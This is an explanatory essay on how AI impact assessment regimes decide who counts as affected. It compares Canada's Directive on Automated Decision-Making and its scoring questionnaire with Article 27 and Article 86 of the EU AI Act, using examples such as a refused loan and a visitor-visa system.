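# Who counts as an affected person in AI impact assessments

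## What an impact assessment does and why it must decide who is affected

An impact assessment is a study of the likely effects of a project, policy or technical system on people and their surroundings. An organisation usually carries one out before committing to a plan. It describes what it intends to build or use, predicts the consequences, proposes ways to reduce the bad ones, and records this in a document that others can check. Planners have done this for roads and pipelines for half a century. Governments now ask for similar studies of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a loan or which family a child-protection worker visits.

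Every impact assessment depends on a choice of which people to consider. In the widest sense, an affected person is anyone whose rights, interests or wellbeing a system changes. When a system feeds into thousands of decisions, that group can be too large and scattered for any assessor to examine in full. The rules on AI assessments narrow the group in different ways, so the same person can count as affected under one set of rules but not under another.

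### The usual steps

*Assembling Accountability* (2021), a study of impact assessment by the New York research institute Data & Society, describes a typical example. In 2014 Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of gas wells across 1,840 acres of federal land in Wyoming. Its application for a permit from the Bureau of Land Management required an environmental assessment, so it hired a consultancy. The consultancy's fieldworkers established a baseline by recording the state of the air, soil and water, the vulnerable species living there and any historic remains. The consultants then used research on earlier gas projects to predict what the wells would change, graded each change by severity and suggested remedies. They also compared the plan with a smaller one and with no drilling at all. The Bureau published the assessment, took comments from anyone, and issued the permit.

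Before an impact assessment's fieldwork begins, someone must decide which effects, places and people to examine, a step called scoping. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) points out that in older kinds of assessment the subject matter largely determines the scope, since a privacy assessor looks at privacy and an environmental assessor at environmental resources. The scope is harder to set for software, partly because software is often put to new uses. The paper's example is the credit score, which financial institutions developed for trading debt among themselves and which landlords and insurers now use as well. An assessor who considered only the score's original purpose would have included borrowers but missed tenants.

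Before launch, assessors have to imagine the people a system will affect, using tests, design records and experience with similar systems. After launch, they can interview some of those people. Watkins and colleagues note that supporters of later assessment have a fair point that the effects nobody can predict may be the ones most worth studying. However, a later assessment can only study those effects after the harm has happened.

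### From environmental law to AI

Impact assessment took its modern form in the United States with the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970. Lawsuits, later statutes and scholarship expanded the effects considered well beyond pollution, to include traffic, archaeology, human health and which communities had been harmed in the past. The E-Government Act of 2002 then required US federal agencies to assess how they handle personal information, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation later introduced a data protection impact assessment. Meanwhile, companies began to commission human rights impact assessments, often after a scandal, as Nike did after allegations of child labour among its suppliers.

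Proposals for impact assessments of algorithmic systems followed in the late 2010s. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed them for predictive policing in 2017, and the AI Now Institute, a research group, proposed them for public agencies in 2018. Canada's government soon adopted its own version. The EU's AI Act of 2024 then required some deployers of high-risk AI systems to carry out an assessment. Deployers are organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, and high-risk systems are the classes of system subject to the Act's main duties.

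Data & Society uses the scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. In the Wyoming case, Anadarko was the actor and the Bureau was the forum. By contrast, a company that commissions a human rights assessment fills both roles, because it decides for itself which findings to act on. Government agencies that assess their own privacy practices are in much the same position. When no outside body can send an assessment back, the list of affected people stays as the organisation wrote it.

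Four regimes matter most for the question of who counts.

Canada's Treasury Board, which sets management rules for the federal government, requires federal institutions to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for their automated decision systems. The requirement is binding, although it comes from a policy rather than a statute. The assessment is a questionnaire, which Watkins and colleagues call "checklist-style," and its score determines the system's risk level.

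The EU's AI Act requires public bodies, private providers of public services and certain other deployers to produce a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 96* gives banks and insurers as examples of these other deployers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of this duty to 2 December 2027.

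The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework that any organisation may follow but that NIST does not require. Organisations that adopt it keep their own records of the risks they find, and NIST prescribes no form for them to file.

Environmental law binds the public authorities that carry out, fund or approve projects with significant effects, and indirectly binds developers who need their approval. The main product of an assessment is an environmental impact statement or report, which the authority must take into account when it decides.

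Of the four, then, only the Canadian and environmental duties compel anyone to write an assessment in December 2026.

### Three jobs for one word

In these rules and the arguments about them, "affected" has three meanings. It can refer to the people whose harms the assessment describes, those whose views the organisation seeks, or those entitled to notice, an explanation or a remedy. Watkins and colleagues distinguish between deciding whose interests to consider and deciding whom to invite to take part. Who is entitled to notice, an explanation or a remedy is a third decision, usually covered by a different part of the law.

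Suppose a bank's loan-scoring system gives too low a score to a baker who trades in her own name. The bank refuses her the loan, she closes the shop, and her one employee loses his job. The bank's assessment may well have named the employees of small borrowers among the people at risk, but the bank consulted only loan applicants, so it never heard from him. It also doesn't have to give him an explanation. According to the text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the right to an explanation belongs to an "affected person subject to a decision", which here means the baker. She is the decision subject, the person about whom the system supports a decision. Her employee is a linked third party, someone the decision harms through his tie to her.

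The opposite mismatch can also occur. The Bureau of Land Management took comments on the Wyoming wells from anyone, including people the wells would never affect.

There are decent reasons to draw the three boundaries in different places. Describing another group in a document takes only a paragraph, whereas consulting the group takes time and money, and an organisation can give an explanation only to individuals it can identify. Watkins and colleagues also warn that badly run participation can become a performance of concern, draw vulnerable people into a harmful process, or reveal their weak points to those who would exploit them. A regime that describes many groups but consults few therefore isn't necessarily bad, but it needs a separate justification for each boundary. A broad definition of "affected" at the top of a document settles only which groups are described.

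### Harm, impact and the gap between them

The current debate over who counts goes back to an argument about the word "impact" that Metcalf, Moss and colleagues made in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021). They distinguish the harm people suffer from the impact an assessment records and measures. They argue that assessors construct impacts, in the sense that an institution can act on an impact only once people have agreed how to define it, who will measure it and who must answer for it. Data & Society gives an example from hiring software, where the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is that someone unfairly misses out on a job.

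The impacts an assessment measures can differ from the harms people suffer, partly because an impact is the difference between the world with the project and the world without it, and nobody can observe both. The assessor has to estimate that difference, which favours things with a baseline and a unit of measurement. Environmental assessors, for example, estimate how far a project will raise the level of pollutants in water. They do not measure the illness, spoiled crops or lost enjoyment of a river that make pollution matter.

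Institutions also need a common measure before they can weigh one effect against another. When the Californian city of Menlo Park considered a large development in 2016, its consultants expressed schooling, street safety and jobs as effects on the city budget, according to Data & Society. This made the effects comparable, but it also meant that residents appeared in the analysis as costs or sources of revenue.

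Metcalf and colleagues support the argument with two cases. One is a risk-scoring tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, commissioned to help staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The tool predicted whether someone would refer the child again if staff did not investigate, and whether the county would place the child in foster care if they did. Following the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, Metcalf and colleagues observe that both outcomes are records of what neighbours and officials did, not of harm to a child. A child can suffer a great deal without appearing in these records if nobody reports it, while a family that officials already watch closely will appear often. The score sometimes also drew on records of several generations of relatives, so it could use a grandparent's data even though neither prediction was about the grandparent.

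The other case is the human rights impact assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar, which the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility carried out in 2018, after some 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled to Bangladesh. The consultants recorded an impact on the right to security because Facebook might fail to find and remove accounts that spread hatred or incited violence. Metcalf and colleagues counted two uses of the word "genocide" in the report, both in connection with steps Facebook had taken or could take, and found no mention of the refugee crisis. An assessment in terms of human rights covers everyone, but it doesn't have to identify the people affected, so a reader could finish the finding on security without learning who had been driven from home.

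These cases show that the gap can be very wide, but not how often it occurs, because Metcalf and colleagues chose them as prominent illustrations and neither was an algorithmic impact assessment. The Myanmar study was a human rights assessment made after the event, and Allegheny's tool had gone through several audits but no formal impact assessment. Metcalf and colleagues do credit the Myanmar study, along with public pressure, for Facebook's removal of pages and accounts linked to the Myanmar military, including its commander-in-chief's.

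Metcalf and colleagues focus mainly on which harms get measured, but their argument applies just as well to which people get counted. Every measure covers a particular population. A hiring tool's error rate is calculated only among applicants, so it doesn't reflect how a rejection harms an applicant's children. An assessor who chooses the measure first has therefore decided who is affected without noticing. Even a measure that seems to cover everybody can be based on a particular kind of person. Metcalf and colleagues mention levels of lead exposure that regulators once considered acceptable but that later proved to damage children's thinking and behaviour.

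It seems to follow that assessors should work out who may suffer, and how, before they choose what to measure. Data & Society recommends the same order for harms. But some people's harms will have no good measure and will only be described, which makes them harder for officials to compare and easier to ignore. Metcalf and colleagues don't dispute this. Institutions quantify effects so that they can act on them, and an assessment can protect people only if someone can act on it.

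A harder problem is what Metcalf and colleagues call the assessor's regress. To know whether an assessment has caught the harms that matter, we need to know which harms are possible, and we find that out by carrying out an assessment. The same problem arises with people. If the assessor leaves out a group at the scoping stage, that group will not appear in the results, and its absence will look like evidence that the system does not affect it. They add that the people who suffer most tend to have the least power over the process, so the omissions are unlikely to be random.

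They propose that regulators, companies, independent investigators and affected communities reach agreement before a forum with real authority. None of these groups knows enough alone. A company understands its system but tends to accept its own definition of compliance, outside investigators often cannot see the design, and people who live with a system know its effects firsthand. The proposal is plausible, but it assumes part of the answer to who counts, because somebody has to identify the affected communities before inviting them. An open comment period like the one in Wyoming helps a little, since people whom the assessor forgot can comment without an invitation. But they first have to find out that the assessment exists and that it concerns them, which would be hard for someone like the baker's employee.

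## Canada: the client who is subject to a decision

Canada's federal government requires an Algorithmic Impact Assessment only when a department automates all or part of an administrative decision about a client, and most of the questions concern that client. The requirement comes from the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019 and has applied to new systems since April 2020. The assessment can also cover other people, but only through a few scattered questions, and only if an official thinks of them.

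### From a decision to a client

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its April 2023 text, defines an administrative decision as one that an authorised official makes under statutory or Crown powers and that "affects legal rights, privileges or interests". The definition does not specify whose. Read alone, it might cover a woman whose father is refused a visitor visa, if a visit from him counts as one of her interests.

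The directive's scope clause mostly rules out that possibility. It applies the directive to systems that officials use to make an administrative decision "or a related assessment about a client". The term "client" comes from the Treasury Board's Policy on Service and Digital, where it means an individual, a business or their representative served by or using a government service. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, last updated in June 2025, describes clients as individuals or businesses. It says the directive does not cover decisions that "do not directly affect the rights, interests or privileges of clients". The words "directly" and "of clients", which are not in the definition of an administrative decision, together exclude the daughter.

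"Client" covers more people than the everyday word suggests. The guide's examples of administrative decisions include opening an investigation into someone's conduct, and its examples of systems within scope include facial recognition that singles people out for extra scrutiny. Few people under investigation would consider themselves users of a service. In practice, the client is the person subject to the decision. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* comes close to this definition when it instructs departments to gather information about "the clients who are subject to the decision".

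In another of the guide's examples, the approval of a new drug for sale, the client is the manufacturer. The patients who will take the drug or go without it are not clients, although their health is the reason for the decision. An assessor can describe them under the question on health, but the department owes its explanation of the decision, and information about how to challenge it, to the manufacturer.

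Some people affected by a federal system are never considered as possible clients because the directive does not apply to the institution or the system. The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency or the investment agency Invest in Canada, whose founding statutes exclude them. It covers the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces. National security systems are exempt, although the guide encourages departments to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can. Systems that only apply a fixed legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, are also out of scope because they do not replace anyone's judgement.

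Research and testing are also out of scope until the results contribute to decisions about real people, so a small live pilot is covered. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department changes them significantly. A change in "the population of clients affected" counts as significant, so extending an old system to a new group brings it into scope.

The 2023 text also excluded the Agents of Parliament, including the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. The fourth review of the directive aimed to reduce the number of excluded organisations, according to the Government of Canada's *Quatrième examen de la Directive sur la prise de décision automatisée* (2025), and the resulting November 2024 draft dropped that list.

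### How "Canadians" became "clients"

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* recommended replacing "Canadians" with "clients", and the directive as amended in April 2023 aims to reduce risks to "clients, federal institutions and Canadian society". The change most clearly benefited foreign nationals. The scope guide confirms that the directive protects non-Canadians inside and outside Canada, which matters because the policy governs visa systems.

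Replacing "Canadians" with "clients" also had a drawback. A person is a client only if they are subject to a department's decision. "Canadian society" covers everyone else, but only as a group, and departments don't have to identify which of its members a system might harm.

The same review led the government to include federal employees. The Government of Canada's *DADM 3rd Review Phase 2 Consultation Deck* acknowledged that the directive, which focused on services to the public, left out automated decisions about the government's own staff. One aim of the twelve recommendations in the Government of Canada's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* was then to ensure fair and inclusive decisions for public servants. The amendments of 25 April 2023 extended the directive to internal services, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

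Departments have since published assessments of that kind. One on the Open Government Portal, the government's site for public records, concerns a staffing pilot called Knockri at the Treasury Board Secretariat. Another concerns an AI assistant for the backlog of federal pay cases, where the client can be a public servant waiting for a missing payment from her own employer.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2021) required departments to give a meaningful explanation of a decision to "affected individuals", a phrase that seems to cover more people than "clients". The 2023 text kept the phrase, but the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the November draft from the fourth review, replaced it with "clients". The Treasury Board amended the directive on 24 June 2025, following that review. The final numbering differs from the draft's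 in at least one place, so the wording now in force may also differ, and anyone relying on the clause should check the directive itself.

The change matters less than it first appears to. The duty was always to explain "as prescribed in Appendix C", and in the 2023 text that appendix already required the individual explanation to be given "to the client" whenever a decision at Level II or above denied a benefit or service. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also seems to have read the older phrase narrowly. In January 2025, while "affected individuals" was still in force, its *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) described the duty as explaining decisions to clients. A relative or an employee could have cited the old wording to argue for an explanation, but probably would not have received one.

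### The questions that reach past the client

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to reduce that risk. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives their wording. Many explicitly mention clients and cover what they need, what share of them the system will apply to, whether it works equally well for clients of different ages, races or disabilities, and which of them it will hurt most.

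In question 8.4, the department states whether the project will have major impacts on the number or roles of its staff. This covers the officer whose job the system changes, rather than the public servant whom a system assesses. The answer is yes or no, with no space to describe who loses what. The question covers only the department's own workforce, so it leaves out the staff of a business that loses a permit.

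Question 8.20 is about people whom the department does not put through the system. Suppose a tool speeds up some benefit claims while the rest wait for an official. The people who wait may be worse off because the department didn't use the tool on them, and the department has to say whether that could happen. However, the question appears only when the system will apply to a known share of clients that is less than 100%. A department that runs every claim through a sorting tool and fast-tracks half could reasonably answer that the tool applies to 100% of clients, and would then not see question 8.20.

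Those claimants might still be counted under question 8.21, which asks about the impact of "individuals being wrongfully included or overlooked by the system". The department rates this impact from little to very high and explains the rating. The question isn't limited to clients, and it applies to a fraud detector that flags the wrong person as well as a benefits tool that misses someone eligible. But it covers only errors, so it leaves out any harm that a correct decision does to people around the client.

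The question that comes closest to covering indirect effects applies only if a department has tested the system on different groups of clients and found differences in performance. The department must then state whether it has considered and addressed the "downstream impacts" of those differences. A department whose system performed the same for all groups would skip this question, even if the system had far-reaching effects.

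Question 10.4 is the only one in the section on consultation to mention communities. In it, the department states whether it consulted "clients or communities that will be adversely impacted by the system". A department that answers no must explain why it did not consult the adversely affected clients, but the follow-up does not mention communities. This may just be loose drafting, but it means that a department can decide not to consult a community without giving a reason.

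The form also treats benefits and harms unevenly. Near the start, the department describes the positive impacts it expects on "clients and Canadian society". Question 8.18, on who will suffer the most significant negative impacts, covers only clients and groups of clients. An official filling in the form in good faith could count savings for every taxpayer as a benefit but look for harms only among applicants.

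### Individuals, communities and businesses

The directive and its questionnaire differ most in the four questions that measure harm to people. The answers help set a system's impact level, from I (little impact) to IV (very high impact). The comparison below shows how the November 2024 draft defines the interests at stake in those levels, alongside the questions departments answer.

| Interest | Whose interest, in the impact levels | Whose interest, in the question |
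|---|---|---|
| Rights (and, in the question, freedoms) | Individuals or communities | Individuals (8.11) |
| Equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy | Individuals | Individuals (8.12) |
| Health or well-being | Individuals or communities | Individuals (8.13) |
| Economic interests | Individuals, entities or communities | Individuals (8.14) |

The tool's current instructions still refer to communities for rights, health and economic interests, so the mismatch in the draft remains. The last row is the oddest because businesses are clients, yet the question on economic interests is only about individuals.

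The questionnaire lists commercial fishing licences as an example of the decisions it covers. If a system helped to refuse licences to several boats from one harbour, an assessor answering question 8.14 would think first of the owners. The crews are individuals too, so a careful assessor could include them. But the fish plant is an entity, and if the harbour lost its reason to stay open, that would not be any one person's loss. Both effects would count under the impact levels, but under question 8.14 they count only if the assessor describes them as harms to particular people.

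The word "individuals" in these four questions is not limited to clients, so a department can also rate the effect of a decision on linked third parties, such as a client's child or employee. It can mention them in the written explanation it must give for each rating. But nothing prompts the department to think of them, and the instructions tell it to prepare by collecting information about clients.

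Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal government's method for studying how a policy affects different groups of people, might fill part of the gap. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the method considers sex, gender, age, disability, education, ethnicity, economic status, geography, language, race, religion and sexual orientation. The directive has required this analysis for systems at Level II and above since 2023. Under the November 2024 draft, a department must assess how the system, its data and the likely final decision might affect different population groups. The department should cite data where it can and say where data are missing.

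"Population groups" is a wider term than "clients", and an analyst could use it to examine how a childcare benefit decision affects mothers who never applied. But Gender-based Analysis Plus groups people by their own characteristics, while a linked third party matters because of a tie to someone else. The business partners of two refused applicants may share none of the listed characteristics. The questionnaire narrows the analysis further, because question 11.3 is whether the department has carried out a Gender-based Analysis Plus "of the data", which will mostly describe the people the system decides about.

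### What the score rewards

The department's answers produce two totals. The first, the raw impact score, has a maximum of 169 points: 55 for data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. The 52 impact points are spread over 20 questions, which also cover how long the effects last and how they affect ecosystems, so harm to people accounts for well under a third of the 169 points.

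The second total, the mitigation score, has a maximum of 77 points. Measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy account for 67 of them, and consultation for 10. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its raw impact score. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. Up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

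A department needs at least 80% of the 77 points, or 62 in whole points, to get the deduction. A department that consults nobody loses 10 points but can still score 67, or 87%, which is five more than it needs.

The deduction can change a system's level when its score is near a boundary. Suppose a system has a raw score of 48, which is 28% of the maximum and puts it at Level II. The deduction lowers the score to 40.8, or 24%, which moves the system to Level I. Peer review and Gender-based Analysis Plus are compulsory only from Level II, so a department that had consulted nobody would no longer have to get an outside expert's opinion or study the effects on different groups. It could earn mitigation points by doing the group analysis anyway, but it already has five more than it needs.

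The same thing can happen further up the scale. A raw score of 95 is 56%, which is Level III, but the deduction lowers it to 48%, which is Level II. In both the 2023 text and the 2024 draft, a human must make the final decision at Level III but need not at Level II.

This arithmetic on the published totals shows what a department could do, but not how often departments do it. There is also a case for giving consultation few points. The form can record that a meeting took place much more easily than whether anyone listened, and a bigger reward would encourage the kind of participation that Watkins and colleagues call a performance of concern. If consultation matters for finding affected people, it might be better to make consultation, with a published account of what people said, a condition of the deduction at higher levels than to give it more points.

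Neither the 2023 text nor the 2024 draft contains a general duty to consult the people a system affects, while Canada's environmental assessment law provides for public participation. The questionnaire lists outside groups, including the general public, unions, Indigenous organisations and "clients or their representatives", but a department can answer no to all of them. For systems at Levels II to IV, the peer review guide recommends including people from affected groups in consultations on the review "where possible". The reviewers are experts who normally have at least five years' experience and must be able to obtain a security clearance.

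The instruction for unknown answers may matter more than any of the weights. When a department does not know the answer to a question, it must choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is strict in the mitigation section, where a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but lenient in the risk section. A department that does not know whether refusals harm applicants' families chooses "little to no impact" and gets the same number of points as one that has investigated and found no harm.

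This scoring rule is an example of the assessor's regress, because the less a department knows about who is affected, the lower the risk it reports. The instruction affects the first assessment most, since departments complete it at the start of the design phase, when they know least. They have to complete a second assessment before launch and review it on a schedule afterwards. The 2024 draft would also make them record client complaints and unexpected impacts. This record would help when a harmed client complains. Someone who isn't a client has no obvious place to send a complaint, although an official who noticed the harm could log it as an unexpected impact.

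### What published assessments record

Departments must publish their final assessments, so it should be possible to count how many assessments name anyone beyond the client. Research has focused on other questions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examines the federal AI Register, a public inventory of AI systems. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials compiled the register partly from Algorithmic Impact Assessments, but an inventory of systems is a poor source of information about the people the assessments describe.

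*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) had earlier criticised the form itself. It discusses a published assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews, and objects that yes-or-no questions such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?" leave no opportunity to elaborate. A reader can't tell from the answer whose stakes the official had in mind. In June 2025 the government updated the assessment tool to give more room to explain impacts, which should make newer assessments more informative on this point.

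The best-documented example is the system that Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses to sort visitor visa applications from abroad. The system automatically approves the eligibility of routine applications and passes them to an officer, who checks whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision (Government of Canada, *Uses of technology across the department*). When IRCC (2022) extended the system to all overseas applications, it stressed that only an officer can refuse a visa and that the system never recommends a refusal.

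*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the assessment of this system with what applicants wrote online. IRCC placed the system at Level II. It rated the impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", on the grounds that the system only sorts applications, automates only favourable findings and follows the law. IRCC reported consulting academics, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, immigration lawyers and people inside government. The paper does not mention applicants or their relatives among those consulted, although its list may be incomplete and the lawyers would have known something about both groups. Only nine of the 65 risk questions called for a long written answer, so the assessment contains little about the people affected.

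Outside review added little on this point. The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the system in 2018, before the directive existed, and IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) warns that the review does not cover everything the directive requires. Das and colleagues found that the council mainly evaluated the modelling and that it praised the choice of a decision tree for its transparency.

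To study the applicants' side, Das and colleagues gathered about 3,200 posts from five immigration forums on Reddit, sorted them by topic with software, and closely read the three groups specifically about visitor visas. People compared waiting times, which had grown from about 210 days to more than 390, and tried to guess why officers had refused them. Their reasons for applying often involved somebody else, such as a wedding, a visit from parents, or a job with a start date. Das and colleagues conclude that delay and uncertainty are themselves harms that spread through families, and that the assessment does not adequately capture them.

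The posts are good evidence that visa decisions affect relatives, but weak evidence about this system. The three groups made up only about 5% of the collection, and Das and colleagues do not present them as representative. More importantly, officers make all the refusals, and the writers were describing the whole visa process. We can't tell from the posts whether automatic approvals might lengthen the wait for everyone else or shorten it by giving officers more time.

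IRCC's low rating therefore depends on what the department was supposed to rate. Under the general instructions, the levels measure the impacts of "automating an administrative decision". By that test, a system that only speeds up approvals may well have little effect on anyone's rights. But question 8.11, in its 2025 wording, is about the impacts that "the decision" could have. A visa refusal can keep a family apart at a birth or a funeral, whether or not software had any part in it. On that reading, the department should start from all the effects a visa decision has on people, which clearly include effects on relatives.

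Even then, whether a relative counts as a client would depend on the type of application. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023) reply to a parliamentary inquiry lists seven published assessments, one of which covers applications by spouses and common-law partners already in Canada. A person who sponsors a spouse deals directly with the department and so is probably a client. If the same spouse applies for a visitor visa instead, the partner in Canada has no part in the decision.

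One writer in the Reddit collection applied for visitor visas for her parents and brother, but the applications were refused. After learning she was pregnant, she applied again for her parents because she needed their help with the baby. The federal definition of a client includes representatives, so she might count as one because she handled the applications, but not because she needed her parents' help.

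## The European Union: categories of people likely to be affected

Canada's questionnaire starts with the client, whereas the EU's AI Act starts with the people a system is likely to affect. Under Article 27, an organisation that assesses a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights must list the categories of these people, including those who never applied for anything. The wording is broad, but many organisations don't have to carry out the assessment, and those that do decide for themselves whom to list.

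### Who has to assess

Article 27 covers most of the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which lists areas such as education, employment, public benefits, policing and migration. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must assess these systems before first using them. Recital 96, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, links such services to education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice. Other private deployers must assess only systems that judge people's creditworthiness, or that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

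These limits exclude many people before anyone lists who is affected. A public hospital that buys software to rank job applicants must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, but a supermarket chain, like most private employers, can use the same software without one. Applicants whom the chain rejects and the families who needed their wages will therefore not appear in any such assessment.

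Article 27 also leaves out people affected by several other kinds of system. It exempts systems for critical infrastructure, such as the water and electricity supply. The credit category excludes fraud detection, so a private bank does not have to assess the software that leads it to freeze an innocent customer's account. Car and home insurers have no duty to assess their pricing systems. The article also does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device.

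The legal form of a business can also affect whether Article 27 applies. Annex III covers the creditworthiness of natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies. The baker whose bank refused her a loan traded in her own name, so the bank's scoring system would fall under Article 27. If she had set up a company and the bank had scored only the company, the article would not have applied, even though she and her employee would have lost just as much.

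Sometimes the provider of an AI system decides whether anyone has to assess its impact. A system for an Annex III use is not classed as high-risk if the provider judges that it meets certain conditions and poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that profile people, including many hiring and credit tools, do not qualify for this exception. Providers that use it must document their reasoning and show it to national authorities on request. However, under the European Union's 2026 amendments, they no longer have to include a short summary of their grounds in the information they register, so outsiders will find the judgement harder to challenge.

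### Six elements, one of which controls two others

The table below shows the six elements of the assessment, with invented entries for the loan-scoring system in the baker's case.

| Point | What the deployer must record | What a bank might write |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The processes in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose | Loan officers see the score before deciding on loans to sole traders |
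| (b) | How long and how often it will use the system | Every application, for three years |
| (c) | The categories of people and groups likely to be affected | Loan applicants |
| (d) | The specific risks of harm to those categories | Wrongful refusal; lower scores for women |
| (e) | How it will put human oversight into practice | An officer can override the score |
| (f) | What it will do if the risks materialise, including governance and complaints | Applicants can request a second review |

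The bank has written only "loan applicants" under point (c), which leaves out the baker's employee. Point (d) concerns risks to the categories "identified pursuant to point (c)", so the bank looks only for harms to applicants, not to him. Point (f) is about what to do if "those risks" materialise, so the complaints route is for applicants too and leaves him out again.

If the bank's original list omits a group, the bank has little reason to add it later. A deployer must update its assessment when it "considers" that one of the elements has changed or is out of date, and leaving a group out at the start doesn't count as a change. A regulator could object that the original list never satisfied point (c), but it would first have to identify the missing group on its own.

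The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, of the results of its impact assessment, but Article 27 does not require the authority to approve them. The Spanish consumer federation CECU considers this a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting a form (*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, 2025). The Act sets maximum fines for breaches of a deployer's general duties but not for breaches of Article 27, so national law determines the penalty for those.

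Bodies that protect fundamental rights, including those that deal with discrimination, may be better at spotting a group that an assessment has left out. Under the 2026 amendments, they can obtain documents they need for their work through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the deployer if necessary. This provides an outside check, but only if such a body already has a reason to look.

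A deployer can also rely on an earlier assessment in "similar cases", or on one the provider has carried out. This saves work when twenty councils buy the same benefits software, but if the first council left out claimants' children, the other nineteen can easily leave them out too.

### What the wording lets in and keeps out

Point (c) covers the "categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" by the system's use "in the specific context".

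Point (c) uses "affected" without "directly", the word that helps to exclude relatives in Canada's guide. The Act's drafters could have used the narrower expression in its article on staff training, which, as amended in 2026, refers to the people "on whom the AI systems are to be used". A bank uses its scoring system on the baker, but the use also affects her employee. This difference in wording is a good argument that point (c) includes linked third parties, though the courts have not yet tested it.

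In practice, however, the information available to a deployer will focus on the people on whom the system is used. Point (d) requires the deployer to take account of the provider's instructions, which may describe how well the system performs for those people. These instructions can help the deployer find applicants who get unfair scores, but they don't help it find anyone's employees. Recital 96 makes clear that deployers should also consider other relevant information.

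A "category" is a kind of person, so a bank can list the employees of future borrowers without knowing their names, and it does not have to count or contact them. But the article does not say how narrow a category must be. "Loan applicants" is a category, and so is "self-employed women with irregular incomes", but only the narrower one would help the bank spot a likely problem. Recital 96 refers to "specific categories" of people, but in point (c) "specific" describes only the context.

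The phrase "natural persons" excludes businesses and charities, but not the people who own them or work for them. The word "groups" seems to broaden the category. If software leads the police to patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, the residents may suffer together, including those whom officers never stop. A deployer could list the neighbourhood as a group, like the harbour community in the Canadian fishing example. It would then have to explain which fundamental right the group had lost, which may be difficult because most such rights belong to individuals.

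"Likely" is the hardest word to apply because the Act doesn't specify whether the harm has to be likely for each person or for somebody in the category. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 decisions a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an applicant's employee to lose their job. The harm is unlikely for any one employee, but the lender should expect about ten such losses a year, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. Point (c) is about categories, so it fits better to ask whether the harm is likely for somebody in the category, which would include the employees. A category might still be excluded if the harm is rare, even if it is terrible.

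The deployer considers only the effects of the system's "use". This leaves out people harmed during the system's development, such as badly paid workers who labelled its training data. It also leaves out people whose records the developer used without their knowledge, unless the deployer's use affects them too.

The "specific context" then limits the assessment to the deployer's own circumstances. This is useful because a benefits tool may hurt different people in a port city than in a farming district. But a lender does not have to consider tenants whose landlords later obtain the same credit score, a gap Watkins and colleagues pointed out. No one has to add up the effects of several deployers, either. If five banks use one scoring product and all refuse the same person, each can report a single refusal, even though the applicant has nowhere left to borrow.

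### An undefined term and a narrower right

The Act uses the term "affected person" but never defines it, and point (c) does not use it. Article 2 applies the Act to affected persons located in the EU, so it is unclear whether a visa applicant's mother in another country counts as one. Point (c) has no geographical limit, and a careful deployer would include her. The 2026 amendments do little to clarify the term. Their preamble refers to "providers, deployers and other affected persons", which taken literally would make the companies that build and use AI affected persons too.

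Article 86 entitles an affected person to an explanation only if they are subject to a decision that the deployer based on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on them, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

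The baker would probably meet these conditions. Naming her employee in the assessment would not give him the same right, but the wording of Article 86 helps his case under Article 27. If "affected person" already meant someone about whom a deployer makes a decision, the words "subject to a decision" would be unnecessary, so the term must cover more people than Article 86 does.

Article 86 covers more organisations than Article 27 but fewer people. It applies to private employers and all other deployers of Annex III systems, except systems for critical infrastructure. The job applicant whom the supermarket rejects may therefore be entitled to an explanation, even though the supermarket never had to work out whom its software might harm.

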